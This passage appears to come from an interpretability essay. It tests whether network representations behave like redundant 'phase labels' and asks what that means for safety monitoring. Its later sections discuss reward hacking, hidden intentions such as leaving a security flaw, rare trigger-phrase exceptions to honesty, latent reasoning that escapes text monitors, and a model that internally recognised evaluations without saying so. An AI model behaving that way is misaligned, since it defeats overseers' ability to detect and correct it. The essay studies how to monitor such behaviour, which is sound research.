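The third premise belongs to a wider dispute. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge towards a common statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test this, they gave images to one network and the matching captions to another, then compared which other items each network placed closest to a given item. The overlap grew with the networks' capability. If there are 1,000 items and we compare the ten nearest, two unrelated networks would overlap by about 1%.

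Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that greater depth or width can raise similarity scores even when networks have not become more alike. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence shown by global measures disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

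*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. The local measure depended only on which items were related, while the global measures also depended on numerical distances or similarities. The researchers therefore compared minimum spanning trees, which join all the items using links with the smallest total length. Larger networks had more of these links in common too, but the trend flattened as the researchers required the links' lengths to match more closely.

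The latest paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), points out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. About 88% of the links that the trees shared were of this kind, so the tree test mostly repeats the neighbour test. But Shi and colleagues found that the correction for chance can remove a trend by itself, because it applies to the best match among all pairs of layers. In one family of language models, the correction changed the measured trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

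Much of this dispute doesn't matter for phase labels. Two networks can share a label even if their distances differ, provided they group the same inputs together. Shi and colleagues prove that if inputs have exactly the same neighbours in two networks, the networks also have the same connected groups of inputs. Approximate agreement on neighbours guarantees less, because a single extra link can join two groups.

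Networks with identical outputs can even differ in which points they store closest together. Suppose one network stores two numbers as $(a,b)$, and another stores them as $(a,10b)$ and divides the second number by 10 before using it. In the first network, $(0,1)$ is closer to the origin than $(3,0)$ is. The second network stores these points as $(0,10)$ and $(3,0)$, so the second point is now closer. Shi and colleagues prove that in a simple linear autoencoder, the training procedure determines which of many such equivalent forms the network learns. A researcher could fit an equally good linear probe to either network, but couldn't move a probe from one to the other without refitting it.

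Where the researcher looks in the network also matters. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares language models from separate training runs. Attention heads vary considerably between runs, especially in the middle layers, while the residual stream is more consistent. Networks may therefore share a label even if each computes it differently.

A further objection from a reader of Wentworth's plan was that networks learn by small improvements, so what they learn depends on which improvements are available along the way. If a mechanism has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, the learning time is roughly proportional to $e^{1000c}$ for some constant $c$, compared with $e^{50c}$ if the largest group that must appear at once has 50 parts. Two networks could therefore learn different concepts even if one concept would be best for both. The objection applies less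 to a magnet's majority direction, because even one spin is useful evidence of it.

Another reader doubted that an AI would find concepts such as love and humour natural, since they may depend on having a human kind of mind. A language model has to predict people who use these concepts, so training puts some pressure on it to learn them. But predicting how people use a concept doesn't require generalising it to new cases as they would, and the plan needs the AI to generalise human values in that way. The same reader thought Wentworth was building a general theory from too few concrete cases.

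*The Plan − 2025 Update* concedes that natural latents are much better at explaining what information a network has to pass on than how the network represents it. The premise that different networks represent information in a similar form is therefore still mostly a hope. The agreement already seen between networks may also come partly from shared training data, since many models learn from much the same web pages.

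Even a shared label is useful only if an interpreter can find it. A probe needs examples with known labels, so it can't discover a concept nobody has thought of. Redundancy partly solves this, because researchers could search for any variable that can be inferred from each of several separate passages. It also makes a known label easy to read. If nine probes are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 99.9% of the time.

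### Stable regions in activation space

A phase label should survive small disturbances. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for similar robustness in language models. They gradually blended one prompt's activations after the first layer into another's and measured how the model's final output changed. For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle and then barely changed again. They call the stretches with little change stable regions.

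Untrained networks had no such regions. The boundaries became sharper with training and size, in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Crossing one boundary could reverse the sign of hundreds or thousands of internal gates, so the regions are much coarser than those defined by individual gates. Several other model families showed similar results, but Gemma did not.

But the regions needn't correspond to lasting facts. In one test, the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". These endings lead to different next words, but the difference may not matter a sentence later.

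Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, found that each successive layer of GPT-2 Large flattened the stable regions further. Freezing the output of the attention blocks changed little, but freezing the output of the MLP blocks, which process each token position separately, made the stable regions disappear. Neighbouring spins in a magnet restore one another, whereas successive layers in this network restore the activations at a single position, so the number of layers limits how many times the correction can act.

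The majority vote on a tree shows how a few repeated steps can have this effect. Without errors, each step changes an average $m$ to $(3m-m^3)/2$. An average of 0.1 becomes 0.47 after four steps and 0.998 after eight, while an average of −0.1 becomes −0.998 after eight. The steps therefore bring inputs on the same side of zero close together and move inputs on opposite sides far apart.

Networks appear to be more sensitive to some directions in activation space than to others. Many researchers think networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving the concepts slightly overlapping directions. The overlaps cause interference, which a network would have to remove without erasing the concepts themselves. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for such error correction by pushing activations along directions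 for single concepts, such as wealth and gender, and along mixtures of two concepts. In all six models they tested, pushing along mixtures had less effect than pushing along single concepts.

They describe the difference by an exponent $p$. If a network responds only to the overall size of a push, $p=2$. For wealth and gender they measured 2.4, while random directions gave about 2. If the network is equally sensitive to both concepts, an equal mixture has to be larger by a factor of

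$$2^{1/2-1/p}$$

to have the same effect. For $p=2.4$ this is only 6%, so the effect is consistent with error correction but small.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They looked for basins, regions where a network's layers draw nearby activations together. In one Llama model, refusals and compliant answers fell into separate basins. In another, English, Chinese and Greek text each had a basin, and the English one was the largest. Artificial activations that didn't match real text behaved increasingly like natural ones as they passed through the layers.

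Finlayson and colleagues also used the basins to improve steering. They pushed activations for English text towards Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that its activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On text from a source not used for tuning, this produced Chinese tokens 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. This modest improvement shows that the basins help to predict what the model does.

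In another experiment, they asked a model why the sky is blue and moved the activations at only the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model then refused, and the later tokens also fell into that basin. Flipping a single spin doesn't reverse a large magnet, so this may not be a switch between phases, though it resembles one. The model may have kept refusing simply because the text it was continuing now included the first words of a refusal.

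### Tests for a phase label in a real network

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model's representation of an article as satire behaves like a phase label. They run the model on long passages from many satirical and sincere articles.

Researchers could start by training a probe on one passage and another on a later passage of the same article. The model should read the passages separately, because otherwise attention could carry the answer from one to the other. If both probes work, the belief is redundant. If only one works, the model is probably relying on a cue that appears in only some passages.

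Next, they could check whether the passages are independent once they know the label. If each probe is right 90% of the time for both kinds of article and the errors are independent, the two should agree in

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$$

of articles. If they agree in 90%, the passages share something else that affects both probes, such as the author's style. A stricter test would ask whether activations from one passage help to predict those from the other once the label is known. "Satire" alone will probably fail this test, because two passages also share a topic, names and events. Researchers could add such variables until little dependence remains. The resulting list would be a useful summary of what connects the passages, even if none of its items were phase labels.

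Researchers would test error correction by pushing the model's activations towards satire with different strengths, at one position and at many. Small pushes should fade in later layers and later text. A large push across many positions should switch the belief, but a push at only one position should not. If one position is enough, as it was for refusal, the model isn't storing the belief redundantly at that moment.

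A more demanding test is for hysteresis, where the belief switches at different steering strengths depending on whether the steering is rising or falling. Researchers have to keep the text the same in both directions, because changing it can also move the switching point. Suppose the log odds of satire are $-10+2m+0.1N$, where $m$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the number of satirical examples in the text. If the steering rises when $N=50$ and falls when $N=80$, the belief switches at $m=2.5$ on the way up and at $m=1$ on the way down, even though the formula contains no hysteresis.

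A better version would give the model the same long, neutral text twice, with steering that rises along the text in one run and falls in the other. Attention could carry the effect of earlier steering forward even though the words are identical. If the runs still differed at the same steering strength when the steering changed more slowly, that would be good evidence of a self-sustaining internal state, because a difference caused by ordinary delay would shrink.

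Existing results do not rule out such an effect. Bigelow and colleagues found that their formula, which has no hysteresis, also fit the larger model Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. But the formula fails when steering is very strong, so a hysteresis test would have to distinguish a real switch from a model that has stopped working properly. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes reasoning chains in which misleading prompts push a model towards false claims. The belief scores mostly stayed near 0 or moved sharply to near 1. Two phases could produce this pattern, but so could evidence that accumulates until the model is almost certain.

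Finally, researchers could measure how much contrary text it takes to reverse the model's belief after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. A phase label should become harder to reverse as the context grows. Ordinary inference about a document's source should too, but perhaps only up to a limit. Suppose each token gives 0.01 nats of evidence and sources change every 5,000 tokens on average. Each token multiplies the probability of the wrong source by about 0.99, while the chance of a recent change adds 0.0002. These effects balance when the wrong source has a probability of about 2%, or odds of about 50 to 1 against it. The model gets close to this limit within several hundred tokens, and further context makes little difference.

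| Result | Phase label | Inference about a document's source | Fact stored in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate passages reveal it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distant passages are independent once it is known | Yes | Only if the source explains all they share | No |
| Small pushes fade and large ones switch it | Yes | Yes, if the belief is nearly certain | Possibly |
| Rising and falling thresholds differ for the same text | Yes | Only through a delay | Possibly |
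| Stability grows with context | Yes | Yes, often up to a limit | No |

No single result would be enough to establish the identification. Lasting hysteresis would count against ordinary inference, and agreement between separate passages would count against a fact stored in one place. So far, the evidence from activations is mostly about small disturbances and switching, which distinguish least between the explanations.

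### Facts that a network stores only once

Many facts that matter for safety aren't redundant. If a random password appears once in a long context, the rest of the text gives no evidence about it, so combining nine probes on other passages doesn't help. Similarly, a coding agent's intention to leave a security flaw in one file may not affect anything else the agent writes until it acts on that intention.

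Rare exceptions are even harder to detect. Suppose a model is honest except when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one prompt in a million. A test on 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it. The exception has to exist somewhere in the weights, but the model's activations on other prompts may not show any sign of it.

One reply is that important facts tend to spread. An agent that pursues a hidden goal for hundreds of steps makes many choices that depend on it, so the goal becomes easier to read, though this may happen only after the agent has caused harm.

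Some dangerous behaviour has a broad internal signal. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes such a signal for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. Probes can detect the signal in real time and at scale. The argument from phases would lead us to hope for this kind of result, but the probes need only a clear signal and would work just as well if reward hacking had no hysteresis and no phases.

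### Explanation and monitoring

Interpretability researchers have started to favour methods that work without a complete theory. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) explained that a Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable components, but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

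One reason is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Monitors that read only a model's text may therefore miss more, so monitors that read its activations become more important. Anthropic already uses some activation monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

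The phase picture would help explain why such monitors can work. We can read a magnet's direction from a small sample of spins without knowing how each one got its value. If a model's tendency to deceive or refuse were similarly redundant, a monitor could detect it without a full account of the computation behind it. But the picture gives no reason to expect that a monitor could detect a password or a single hidden intention this way.

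Reading those facts requires a tool that can recover the details of a particular activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model's activations represented its situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this.

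Such a tool doesn't depend on redundancy, but researchers have to apply it in the right place. If an intention is visible at only one position in 100,000, reading 1,000 random positions has a 1% chance of finding it. Reading every position with a text generator would take far more compute than running a simple probe. After an incident, the search is easier because the harmful action shows investigators where to start. Lindsey cites such investigations as another reason for the team's new priorities, because the investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.
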